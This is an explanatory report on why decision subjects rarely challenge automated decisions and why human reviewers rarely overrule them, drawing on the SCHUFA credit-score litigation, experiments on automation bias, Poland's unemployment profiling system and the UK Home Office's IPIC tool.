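# How often people accept automated decisions without challenge, and what that means for explanation rights

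## What counts as accepting an automated decision

An automated decision is one that a computer system makes about a person, or that a human makes relying on the system's output. Banks use these systems to grant or refuse loans, employers use them to sort job applications, and online platforms use them to remove posts. Many laws give the person the decision is about, called the decision subject, a right to ask why it went against them or to challenge it. Most people never use these rights, and the staff who are supposed to check the system's output often let it stand. Whether either counts as acceptance depends on who failed to object and what that person knew. The history of one refused loan shows most of these differences.

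### One refused loan

In July 2018 a woman applied for a 5,000-euro loan from EasyCredit, a product of the German lender TeamBank. TeamBank obtained a score for her from SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit agency. The score estimates how likely a person is to repay, based on the past behavior of people with similar characteristics. SCHUFA calculated hers as 85.96%, using a scorecard specific to TeamBank. The bank classed this as "significantly increased to high risk" and rejected her application. SCHUFA's database held no negative payment entries about her, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*.

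TeamBank was the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses a system to make decisions. A reviewer is a person inside the deployer who can accept or change the system's output. The case note *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)* records that a bank employee made the final decision to refuse, and that the bank gave the score heavy weight. That employee was the first person who could object, but had little basis for objecting because SCHUFA treats the factors in its scores and their weights as trade secrets. The employee had a percentage and a risk class but no explanation of how they were produced.

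The employee's part in the refusal also matters legally, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A solely automated decision has no meaningful human involvement, so a refusal made by an employee seems to fall outside the restriction. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) closed much of this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) by holding that where a lender relies heavily on a score, producing the score is itself the automated decision.

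The second party who could object was the applicant, whom the court papers call OQ. In August 2018 she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had calculated the score, and she asked it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score, described its methods in broad terms and withheld the rest. It added that its customers, the lenders, made the actual decisions. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, uses the term "organised irresponsibility" for this long-standing pattern, in which the bank and SCHUFA each refer the customer to the other.

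OQ had mainly asked for an explanation, an account of how or why someone reached a decision. Contestation goes further than that, to challenging the decision before someone who can change it. An appeal is contestation through a formal procedure. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed 65 submissions on Australia's proposed AI ethics framework and found that most respondents pictured one of two procedures: internal review by the body that made the decision, or external review by a tribunal, ombudsman or court. The paper also separates contestation from recourse, which in computer science means changing one's own circumstances so that the model produces a different result. For example, an applicant who is refused, pays off a credit card and applies again is using recourse, and has not disputed the refusal.

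These distinctions affect what a statistic can show. The CJEU's account of OQ's dispute does not mention her asking TeamBank to reconsider the loan. A count of appeals against TeamBank's refusals might well leave her out, even though she spent more than five years in court over the explanation.

The third party was an outside body, a category that includes regulators, courts, ombudsmen and campaign groups. OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. In June 2020 the commissioner declined to act, saying nobody had established a breach by SCHUFA. OQ then took the commissioner to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question about scores to the CJEU. The Wiesbaden court ruled in her favour on 19 November 2025, more than seven years after her complaint. The commissioner now has to make SCHUFA explain the score.

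In that case, the reviewer accepted the score, the decision subject objected, and the outside body at first found nothing wrong. Other cases followed a different pattern. In September 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company 492,000 euros over a system that decided credit applications with no human input and wrongly declined people with good credit scores, according to *ETid-2892* in Enforcement Tracker's database of GDPR penalties. In Austria, the campaign group noyb filed a complaint for a customer whom an energy supplier had rejected after an automated credit check. The Austrian authority found the scoring unlawful and restricted it immediately, according to PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful*. Such an order can protect customers who never complained, although someone still had to bring the first case.

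### Five states behind silence

Suppose TeamBank had sent the same refusal to five other applicants and none of them wrote back. The bank's files would look the same in every case, but the applicants could be in very different positions.

One possibility is that the person agrees with the decision. An applicant with several unpaid bills reads the letter and thinks the refusal is fair. This is acceptance in the ordinary sense, but it doesn't prove the decision was right. Someone with a clean file like OQ's might agree with a mistaken refusal because they assume the bank must have a good reason.

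A person may also not know that a decision was made. Lyons and colleagues cite reports by the AI Now Institute, a research group, that American states using algorithmic systems had failed to notify people of decisions about them. If a system reduces a benefit and no letter follows, the claimant may think the payment is smaller because the rules changed.

Other people know about the decision but not that an automated system was involved. A customer who is refused a loan may assume that a clerk read the form. *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, from datenschutz notizen, reports that, according to noyb, people are often unaware that companies use their data for credit scoring at all. Such a customer can still complain to the branch, but has no reason to invoke a right that applies only to automated decisions, or to write to a credit agency they don't know was involved.

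Other people disagree with a decision but don't challenge it. Sarah Myers West surveyed 519 social media users about platforms' removal of content, and 245 of them had not appealed. Lyons, Velloso and Miller report in *Designing for Contestation* (2021) that some of these users expected no reply. Others may have thought the removal was justified, so not all 245 can be counted as disagreeing.

Finally, a person may want to object but be unable to. The Houston school district evaluated its teachers with a statistical system called EVAAS and ended some of their contracts based on its scores. The company that designed the system kept its source code and method secret, so teachers could not check their scores and had nothing specific to dispute. Twelve teachers and their union eventually persuaded a court that this breached their right to due process. Without the lawsuit, the district's records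 would have shown no successful challenge to the evaluations.

The boundaries between these states are blurred. Some of Myers West's respondents said they did not know how to lodge an appeal, which falls somewhere between choosing not to challenge a decision and being unable to. A deployer also cannot tell from its own records which group a person belongs to. It would have to ask, and it would first have to tell anyone unaware of the decision about it.

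### Naming, blaming, claiming

Sociologists of law were working on this problem well before automated decisions became common. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1981) starts with a population living downwind of a nuclear test site. Some of these people have developed cancer from the radiation, and some of the sick do not yet know it. They have to perceive the injury before they can seek a remedy, a step the paper calls naming. The next two steps are blaming and claiming, and a dispute results if the other side rejects the claim.

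| Step | What has to happen | In the loan case | Who drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming | The person recognises that an experience has harmed them | OQ learns that TeamBank has refused the loan | People who do not know of the decision, or who think it fair |
| Blaming | The person holds someone else at fault and believes that something could be done | She suspects SCHUFA's data and its score | People who blame themselves, or who cannot tell which organisation decided |
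| Claiming | The person tells the party at fault and asks for a remedy | She writes to SCHUFA in August 2018 | People who complain only to friends, expect no answer or find no procedure |
| Dispute | The other party rejects the claim in whole or in part | SCHUFA gives her the score and withholds the weights | People who give up after the first answer |

Felstiner and colleagues concluded that only a small fraction of injurious experiences become disputes and that most of the rest drop out early. This conclusion rests on studies of consumer complaints and legal problems in the 1970s, so the proportions do not carry over to credit scores or benefit systems. The mechanism, in which people see a harm as normal and so don't challenge it, applies better. Shipyard workers who installed insulation assumed they would have trouble breathing after ten years, and asbestosis became a ground for compensation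 only once they stopped seeing this as normal. A run of loan refusals can seem just as normal to someone who has never had easy credit.

Automated decisions can make it harder for people to blame someone else for a bad outcome. People who blame themselves for a bad experience are less likely to see it as an injury or complain about it, and a low score encourages self-blame because it is presented as a description of the person. Someone who looks for an outside cause has to choose between a lender and a credit agency, each of which blames the other.

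The same paper warns that waiving court fees or setting up small claims courts helps people who already have a dispute, so such reforms can widen the gap they were meant to close if poorer or less educated people drop out earlier. A right to an explanation on request is open to the same objection, because a person has to suspect something before asking. Germany's Federal Court of Justice made the early steps matter more in October 2026, when it held that the fuller right to information about a score arises only once someone has lost a contract because of the score.

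Olesen and Hammerslev (2023), in *The dynamic and iterative pre-dispute phases*, reviewed 572 articles that use or cite the naming, blaming and claiming model and found that people do not always follow its steps in order. They name, blame and claim repeatedly, revising each as they go. A customer might ask for their data out of curiosity, find an error in it, and only then understand why a landlord turned them down two years before. It is therefore safer to treat the three steps as necessary conditions for a successful challenge than as a fixed sequence.

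An early critique, *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts*, found the stages indistinct and added that many unperceived injuries "simply have no hope of being recorded". Felstiner and colleagues had allowed for an exception, since a researcher could identify house buyers with unfair loan contracts by reading the contracts. With automated decisions, that exception covers many more cases, at least where the deployer keeps the inputs and outputs, because somebody could then find a wrong refusal in the files even if the applicant never noticed it.

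### Two hard cases

A person may never see a job advertisement because an advertising system estimated that she was unlikely to click on it. This is an automated decision in the broad sense, since the system selected some people and passed over others. It is much less clear whether it also meets the GDPR's test of a legal or similarly significant effect. The regulation's recitals mention "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention", but she never applied for the job.

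We cannot infer her opinion from her silence. Felstiner and colleagues define an injurious experience as one that the person "disvalues", and she cannot disvalue an event that she does not know took place. Unlike the cancer patient downwind of the test site, she will never have symptoms to alert her. She would learn little even from the full log of her own case, because she might not have wanted the job and the system may have passed over thousands of people for harmless reasons. A fault would show up only in a comparison of groups, for instance if the system showed the advertisement mostly to men. Several of the submissions that Lyons and colleagues analysed make the general point that discrimination is hard to perceive from a single case. No reviewer looks at each placement either, so only an outside body, or the deployer checking its own results in bulk, could find such a fault.

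The opposite difficulty arises when the error favours the person. Suppose a system pays a claimant 80 euros a month too much. If she notices, she may say nothing. By the "disvalues" test she has suffered no injury, so the sequence of naming, blaming and claiming never begins. The decision is still wrong, and somebody else bears the cost. It may also become an injury later, if the agency finds the mistake and demands that she repay two years of overpayments she has already spent.

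This case shows why two common measures, the acceptance rate and the appeal rate, are not interchangeable. The acceptance rate is the share of a system's outputs that reviewers leave unchanged, including any errors for or against the claimant. The appeal rate covers only adverse decisions and is the share that claimants formally challenge, so it excludes errors in their favour. An agency that learned about its mistakes only from appeals would hear about many underpayments but almost no overpayments, while a reviewer with access to the claimant's file could catch either.

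### A reviewer's acceptance and a decision subject's silence

Reviewers know that the system exists, see its output and can change it. When they let a wrong output stand, the cause must be how they weigh it against other evidence, which psychologists study as automation bias, or the time, information and authority that their employer gives them. The employer can remedy this by providing better evidence, allowing more time for each file or making it safe to overrule the system. Anyone with the logs can also detect a reviewer's acceptance by comparing the output with the final decision.

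A decision subject may have none of these advantages. People who do not know about a decision need notice of it, those who cannot make sense of it need an explanation, and those with nowhere to take an objection need a procedure. Somebody else has to object on behalf of the person who never saw the advertisement. Training TeamBank's employee to be more sceptical of scores would not have helped an applicant who wrongly blamed her own finances after the refusal arrived, and a clearer letter to the applicant would not have changed how the employee read the score.

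For many solely automated decisions, the GDPR guarantees a right to human intervention "on the part of the controller", which in practice means by a member of the deployer's own staff. A person who has noticed the decision, found out who was responsible and worked out how to complain may therefore get a reviewer who sees the same score and has the same reasons to trust it.

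## Automation bias in people who review an algorithm's output

The GDPR's right to human intervention lets people who object to an automated decision have a human review it, so the right's value depends on how well reviewers catch wrong outputs. Reviewers can miss an error through no fault of their own, either because the rest of the file supports the output or because there is nothing else to look at. Automation bias is the narrower failure of following an automated output, or assuming nothing is wrong because the system raised no alert, when available evidence shows that the system is wrong.

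### Omission, commission and the evidence within reach

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. In 1992 Kathleen Mosier and colleagues simulated an engine fire and gave pilots an automated checklist with an instruction to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three-quarters complied, although cockpit instruments contradicted the instruction. Only a quarter made the same mistake with a traditional checklist. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, class the mistake as an error of commission, which means acting on a wrong output. An error of omission means failing to act because the system raised no alarm, as when a pilot on autopilot misses a drift in altitude that the altimeter shows. In a benefits office, stopping a valid claim because the system flagged it would be an error of commission, and paying a claim with an obviously forged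 payslip because the system flagged nothing would be an error of omission.

Accepting a wrong output shows automation bias only if the reviewer had access to evidence against it. Jovchevski and colleagues count evidence as accessible if someone with the expertise for the job could have recognised it with full effort. They exclude evidence that a reviewer could reach only with an unreasonable burden, for instance because of a crushing workload. TeamBank's employee could not see how SCHUFA had calculated OQ's score, and so may have had little evidence against it. If so, accepting the score was not automation bias, even if the score was wrong.

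Automation bias has a weak form, in which people don't check the evidence available to them, and a strong form, in which they see that evidence and follow the output anyway. Lyell and colleagues (2017) found the weak form in an experiment in which 120 final-year medical students used a simulated prescribing system. In the simpler scenarios, wrong advice raised errors of commission by 65.8% and errors of omission by 33.3%, compared with students who had no advice, partly because the students looked up less of the information that would have exposed the mistake.

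Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) asked people to decide whether to cooperate with a partner after studying the partner's past choices. Among those who thought the partner was very likely to let them down, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% cooperated when an adviser labelled as AI recommended it. Advice labelled as coming from a human expert had no significant effect.

Whether the strong form is a bias is open to dispute. People who doubt their own judgement and have seen a system do well may be sensible to defer to it. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that overtrust depends on how good the system is, not on how confident its user feels. They imagine a loan officer who thinks an applicant with irregular but legitimate income is probably creditworthy. The officer knows that the scoring system learned from data with too few gig workers, but adopts its high-risk label anyway. This argument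 is convincing for the officer, who knew of a specific weakness. It is less convincing for a reviewer who knows only that the system is usually right, because deferring may then be the best policy available, even if it produces some errors.

### Four things that look similar

Complacency is the concept most closely related to automation bias. Researchers measure it by comparing how many malfunctions people detect when a machine runs a task and when they run it by hand. It therefore describes lax monitoring over a period, whereas automation bias concerns a particular decision. Complacency overlaps heavily with the weak form of automation bias.

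Relying on a system is justified when it consistently outperforms people at something they can't verify in a reasonable time. People may also follow a system that they don't much trust. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that risk-assessment tools predicted behaviour well but preferred to use them anyway, because the tools lowered the personal and professional risk of a decision. Such deference comes from the institution's incentives, but it can harm a defendant as much as deference based on trust.

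Anchoring means giving too much weight to an early piece of information, such as a number on the screen. Researchers measure the pull of advice with a ratio:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 20% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, then sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30%. The pathologist has moved 10 points across a 20-point gap, so the weight of advice is 0.5. This is generally a rational way to use independent, well-meant advice, according to work cited in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026). If the true figure was 35%, the pathologist's estimate has become more accurate. Automation bias requires a wrong output, but anchoring can occur with good advice too.

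*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) uses the term "selective adherence" for adopting an algorithm's advice when it matches a stereotype. A reviewer who does this might override the system often and still let through the errors that harm one group.

### Two reviewers with the same acceptance rate

A high acceptance rate alone does not prove automation bias, because many different reviewing habits can produce one. Suppose a system gives 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and two reviewers each accept 980. One reads carefully and rejects 20 wrong outputs, while the other rejects 20 at random without reading them and catches about one wrong output, since one in 20 is wrong.

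| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 98% | 98% |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 20 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 30 of 50 (60%) | 49 of 50 (98%) |
| Right outputs rejected | 0 of 950 | 19 of 950 (2%) |
| Wrong decisions after review, if rejecting an output reverses it | 30 | 68 |

Without review, 50 decisions would have been wrong. The careful reviewer reduces this to 30, and the random reviewer raises it to 68. Rejecting 20 outputs at random would catch no errors about a third of the time.

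The acceptance rate is more useful alongside the system's error rate. If 950 of 1,000 outputs are correct, a reviewer who accepts 980 must have accepted at least 30 wrong ones. If the system had made only 20 errors, a reviewer with the same 98% acceptance rate could have judged every output correctly.

Even the careful reviewer's 30 misses don't establish automation bias, because some of those errors may have been impossible to detect from the file. Experimenters can fill in every row of the table because they know which outputs are wrong, but an office that logs only how often its staff override the system can fill in just the top row.

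### What recent experiments measured

A 2026 comparison found a seemingly large difference between cadets and civilians, but its size depends on the choice of denominator. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of their wings and tail. The comparison group was 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Participants made a choice, received advice labelled as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers deliberately made some of the advice wrong.

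In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, cadets switched to follow wrong AI advice about half as often as the public, in 3.9% of trials compared with 9.0%. These percentages include the trials in which the AI was right and nobody could make this error. Kahn and colleagues also estimated the rates for only the trials with wrong advice, adjusting for practice scores, age, sex, attitudes toward AI and exposure to it. Those rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

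Training may not explain the West Point students' results, because people weren't randomly assigned to the academy. The students were also better at the task before they received any advice, getting 77% right in practice against the public's 52%. They took the survey in 2025, while the public took it in 2022, before most people had used an AI chatbot. The adjustment accounts for some of these differences but can't rule out the rest as explanations. The study also tested only errors of commission.

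Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 trained pathology staff, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, a task close to their own job. Two weeks later, they repeated the task with estimates from a working AI model. An answer counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for a common kind of DNA test. In 38 of 560 AI-aided estimates, or about 7%, someone who had been right alone gave a wrong answer when shown a wrong AI estimate. In another 29, someone who had been wrong alone gave a right answer when shown a right one.

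Following the AI did slightly more harm than good by that threshold, but the AI helped people get closer to the true percentage. With no time limit, their average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7. Deference that helps on average can still cause harm near a cutoff, and credit scores and benefit rules use many cutoffs.

The 7% has the same problem as the cadets' 3.9%, because its denominator includes cases where the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong. It may also be too high in one respect, because people who estimate the same image twice will sometimes contradict themselves, and the study had no group that repeated the task without AI. Rosbach and colleagues note that their figure falls within the 6% to 11% that Goddard and colleagues reported in a 2012 review of decision support in medicine. But the studies of this kind that they list from the review date from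 1999 to 2006, mostly involved tasks without images, and used older software, so the agreement does little to confirm the newer figure.

The largest of these experiments, a randomised trial with 2,784 participants, is also the easiest to misread. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that people correct fewer wrong AI suggestions when correcting takes extra effort. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), which reports the trial, supports this, but it is only part of what the trial found. Online workers saw tables from company reports, each with a suggested figure for greenhouse gas emissions, and marked the figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves and presented them as AI-generated. Half the participants only had to mark a wrong figure, while the other half also had to type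 in the right one.

Participants who had to type made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions. They also rejected fewer right ones, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. The accuracy gap disappeared in a regression that controlled for participants' characteristics. The extra work seems to have made people reluctant to reject any suggested figure. Even at equal accuracy, that reluctance is bad for someone whom a system has wrongly refused a benefit, because a wrongful refusal usually does far more harm than a reviewer's needless second look at a sound decision.

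How often participants caught an error also depended heavily on its kind. They caught 82% of misspelled figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell, but only 31% of those that broke a rule printed at the bottom of the screen. It is hard to know how many of the misses were due to automation bias, because every participant received suggestions. A group working from the tables alone might have misapplied the same rule.

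### Evidence against a general bias

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for automation bias in three Dutch studies with 2,854 participants and did not find it. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that clashed with other evidence about the teacher. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. In the first two studies, members of the public were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert. The third study gave the same result with 1,345 civil servants, who are closer to the people who review an algorithm's output.

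The second study also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert, with no significant difference between the two. The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities relied on an algorithm with discriminatory outcomes, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. If so, they may become less alert as memory of the scandal fades.

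These findings conflict less with the other experiments than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked whether people defer more to a machine than to a human adviser. A participant who followed bad advice from both would count as unbiased on that test but biased in the pathology study. The part of the West Point comparison that included human advisers agreed with the Dutch result. Members of the public switched answers in 12.1% of trials after AI advice and 11.1% after human advice, while cadets switched in 6.5% and 6.1%. Neither difference was significant. Klingbeil's cooperation game suggests that the source of the advice does matter. It's well established that people sometimes follow wrong advice against the evidence, but much less clear that they do so because it comes from a machine. If the source makes no difference, replacing the algorithm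 with a human adviser would leave the reviewer's errors unchanged.

Other studies suggest that reviewers don't always defer to an algorithm. *‘Just like I thought’*, a 2023 experiment with Dutch police officers and a mock predictive policing system, found that officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition. Such officers could stop a faulty recommendation that seemed odd to them, but would also resist a sound one that corrected their own prejudice. In the aircraft task, both cadets and members of the public failed to take up correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. Kahn and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, but acknowledge that some participants may have felt sure of their first answer.

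The most direct challenge to the evidence for automation bias is that it is much weaker in studies of experts doing realistic tasks. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The count is approximate because their breakdown of the nine adds up to ten. Five of the studies that found bias used online crowd workers who had no stake in the subject, such as whether a stranger would reoffend. Two used people with relevant expertise but gave them tasks unlike their work. The other three had experts do realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of bias. All four studies that found no bias also had experts do realistic tasks.

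Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that much of the bias in the literature comes from participants who had no reason to try. This is plausible but doesn't fit every study. In the annotation trial, a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no meaningful effect, and Beck and colleagues took this and other signs to mean that people were already trying. However, the bonus was only 75 pence and may have been too small to matter. The tasks could also explain the difference between the groups of studies, because many of the positive ones asked for predictions, which are harder to check than diagnoses. Still, a percentage from an online panel is a poor estimate of how often an experienced caseworker will miss an error.

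### Effort, time, accountability and expertise

Effort has the most consistent effect. People accept more wrong outputs when rejecting one creates work, and some of the studies that Ziadeh and Knoche reviewed found that people rely on AI more when a case has more variables. Requiring reviewers to justify each override in writing, but not each agreement, might push them toward acceptance. This is an extrapolation, because nobody in the annotation trial had to write a justification.

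The evidence on time pressure is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues gave pathology staff a ten-second countdown on half of the images. Right answers turned wrong 19 times in 280 both with and without the countdown. In those cases, though, the average error was 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, and people generally gave the AI's estimate more weight under time pressure. Earlier studies disagree, with some finding that time pressure increases reliance and others that it reduces it. A countdown also doesn't reproduce a heavy caseload well, because a caseload wears people down over days.

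Researchers often list accountability among the factors that matter, and Bengio and colleagues cite it as one reason the size of the bias varies. They say researchers have proposed greater accountability as a remedy for systems that don't use AI. The annotation trial, the pathology study and the West Point comparison did not vary accountability. Beck's bonus came closest, but a small reward for accuracy is different from having to defend a mistake to a supervisor. Accountability can also backfire if an employer punishes people for overruling the system but not for agreeing with it.

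Expertise helps in some settings. Pathology staff gave the AI's estimates less weight if they had more years of experience or had been more confident in their unaided answers. But Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found that wrong AI suggestions made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms. In a 1998 study by Mosier's group, experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones, perhaps because years of working with reliable equipment had led them not to expect trouble.

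In the annotation trial by Beck and colleagues, people who were sceptical of AI accepted fewer wrong suggestions and were more accurate overall. This is a correlation among the 1,230 participants who had filled in a survey a week earlier, so it doesn't show that making reviewers more sceptical would improve their work. The trial also made the first three suggestions either all right or all wrong, which hardly changed performance on the next seven. This casts doubt on the popular advice to show new users a system's mistakes, which is suggested by Bengio and colleagues' claim that early interactions with a system strongly shape later behaviour.

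### Whether an explanation helps the reviewer

There is only weak evidence that reviewers spot more bad outputs when they can see the reasons for them. In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021), explanations made people more willing to accept an AI's help but no more accurate. Zhang and colleagues found that explanations beyond a statement of the AI's confidence had no significant effect on trust and could make joint decisions less accurate. Explanations also had no effect on the Dutch police officers' trust in recommendations.

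In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people with no legal expertise to grant or deny parole, sometimes with AI advice and sometimes with advice plus a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The researchers made the advice right exactly half the time, so following it was no better than guessing. Warning participants about bias did not measurably reduce how often they agreed with the advice. They agreed in 58.9% of cases without the chart and 56.6% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%, but with the chart, a larger share of the people denied parole had in fact reoffended.

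An explanation can increase misplaced trust. Dzindolet and colleagues told participants that an automated aid had made twice as many errors as they had. Participants who also heard why the aid might make mistakes trusted it more than those who didn't. A plausible reason for an error can make the error seem like an exception. A fluent explanation of a refusal may similarly lead a reviewer to trust the system more than they should.

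The results that favour explanations tend to involve information that people can use to test an output. Some of the studies that Ziadeh and Knoche reviewed found that information about how a model worked overall, including its training data and known biases, reduced over-trust, but others found no effect. When an AI marks a spot on a scan or a passage in a text, people can look at it and judge for themselves, which they can't do with a credit score. Telling TeamBank's employee that "payment history" had lowered OQ's score would have explained the refusal, but the employee could have tested that explanation only by seeing the entries behind it.

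The timing of a recommendation may matter more than its explanation. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely more on a recommendation when they see it before forming a view of the case. When they form a view first, they tend to use the AI more appropriately and decide more accurately. This takes longer, which reduces the savings that led the deployer to buy the system. It also leaves a record of the reviewer's own judgement, so an auditor could later distinguish a reviewer who agreed with the system from one who deferred to it.

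## Why officials and loan officers rarely overrule or question a system at work

Reviewers who distrust a system may still accept its output, because overruling it can take extra time, draw a supervisor's attention or cost part of a bonus. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) says in *How Context Matters* that research on oversight has concentrated on cognitive limits and neglected such pressures, which the study groups into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. In the study's example, a Polish system for sorting unemployed people, staff could overrule the computer but almost never did.

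### How Poland scored its unemployed

From May 2014, Polish job centres assigned every registered unemployed person to one of three "profiles of assistance", which determined what help the person could apply for. Profile II offered the widest choice of programmes. Profile I, for people thought to need little help, offered fewer, including money to start a business. Profile III covered about a third of the unemployed and excluded them from all the regular programmes. They could join special programmes instead, but 38% of local offices offered none, according to *E-government in the welfare state* (2016) by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group that campaigned against the system.

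The profile came from 24 questions. The software answered eight of them from existing records, such as the person's age, sex, education and time out of work. A counsellor covered the other 16 in an interview, choosing answers from fixed lists that the unemployed person could not see. Each answer earned 0 to 8 points, and more points meant the person seemed harder to employ. The software added the points into two totals, one for "distance from the labour market" and one for readiness to return to it. It then multiplied the totals by coefficients and compared the results with fixed cut-offs.

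The Ministry of Labour tuned this formula to put 60% of people in profile II and 20% in each of the other two. Niklas reports in *Profiling the unemployed* that the actual split was 2% in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III. The formula did not estimate anyone's chance of finding work, so a counsellor who doubted a result had no forecast to test it against, and the law said only that help should suit the person's needs. The ministry also kept the scoring rules secret until a court ordered their release in 2016.

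### What counsellors could change

Counsellors could accept the computer's profile without giving a reason, but to replace it with another they had to type a justification. The software displayed a warning, highlighted in green, that it recorded all changes, and the ministry could inspect these records.

Counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles, according to a 2015 ministry letter cited in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska). AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* gives an early figure of just under 1%, which is consistent with the letter. The later *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) gives a looser figure of below 4%. Counsellors therefore accepted more than 96% of profiles by every count, and more than 99% by the ministry's. Not knowing that they could change a profile explains little of this, because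 49.3% of counsellors had done so at least once.

Lack of time also helps explain why counsellors rarely overruled the system. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people for each counsellor, and by December the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes. The next year, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less, which leaves at most 15 seconds on average for each of the 16 questions. One short-staffed office processed 60 to 70 people a day. Typing a justification could take up much of the time set aside for the next person.

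AlgorithmWatch reports that staff also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change to a profile. Accepting a bad profile was much less risky for staff, because the unemployed person had no right of appeal and could ask for a new profile only if their circumstances had changed.

Some counsellors also benefited from the profiles the system assigned. In one office, staff saw people in profile II up to once a week, but people in profile III as rarely as twice a year. A counsellor there told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that not having to look after profile III was "a big plus", because it freed time for people she could help. Moving someone out of profile III would have added to her workload. It could also have hurt the office's job placement figures. The government gave extra money to offices that got more people into work, and managers could pay some of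 it out as bonuses.

The ministry's handbook did little to encourage counsellors to look for faults in the score. It allowed them to change a profile if they sensed a discrepancy between a person's attitude and their answers. So the override served mainly to guard against unemployed people lying, and only secondarily to check the formula.

Staff did not have to trust the system to follow it. In an official evaluation, 80% of job centres wanted profiling changed and 44% called it useless in their daily work. Assuming those 44% handled an average share of cases, their staff would have changed only about 1.3% of profiles even if they had made every change reported in the ministry's letter. Automation bias may have contributed, but it seems unlikely to be the main reason why people who thought a tool useless followed it almost every time.

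The Polish figures cannot show how many of the accepted profiles were wrong. They also cannot show what effect the justification box had, because every office had it.

### Changing the answers instead of the result

The computer decided less than the override rate suggests, because counsellors could influence the profile through the answers they entered. The list of 22 obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness or a criminal record. For a homeless person, one counsellor ticked "too much competition" if she thought the problem was the missing address, and a lack of job-seeking skills if she thought it was hygiene. Counsellors also had to interpret conditional answers. If someone was willing to commute three hours a day for good pay, the counsellor had to decide whether that counted as readiness.

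Some counsellors deliberately chose answers to steer the result. Niklas found that some offices treated the computer's decision as final, while others used it as one part of a broader assessment or adjusted the profile to what the person wanted. If a counsellor changed the answers to get the desired profile, the software would have recorded an acceptance. An auditor comparing its outputs with the final decisions would see agreement, even though the counsellor had in effect made the decision.

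Some of the unemployed people whom Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska interviewed had not understood that they were being profiled, and one did not know that profiles existed. The successful challenge came from Poland's Human Rights Commissioner, who took the system to the Constitutional Tribunal. In 2018 the Tribunal ruled that parliament, not a minister, should have specified what data the tool could use. It decided the case on that procedural point, so it did not settle whether a right to overrule the tool is an adequate safeguard when job centre staff hardly ever use that right. The government abolished profiling in 2019.

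### The Home Office's recommendations

Green (2021) observes in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that human oversight has become a central part of efforts to regulate government algorithms around the world. The Polish case suggests that such oversight can depend on details as small as a text box, and the British immigration system has a similar one.

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which searches its records and recommends what immigration action an official should consider next. *Automating the hostile environment*, by the campaign group Privacy International, reports that officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. It also reports that they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The group obtained training materials after a year of freedom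 of information requests.

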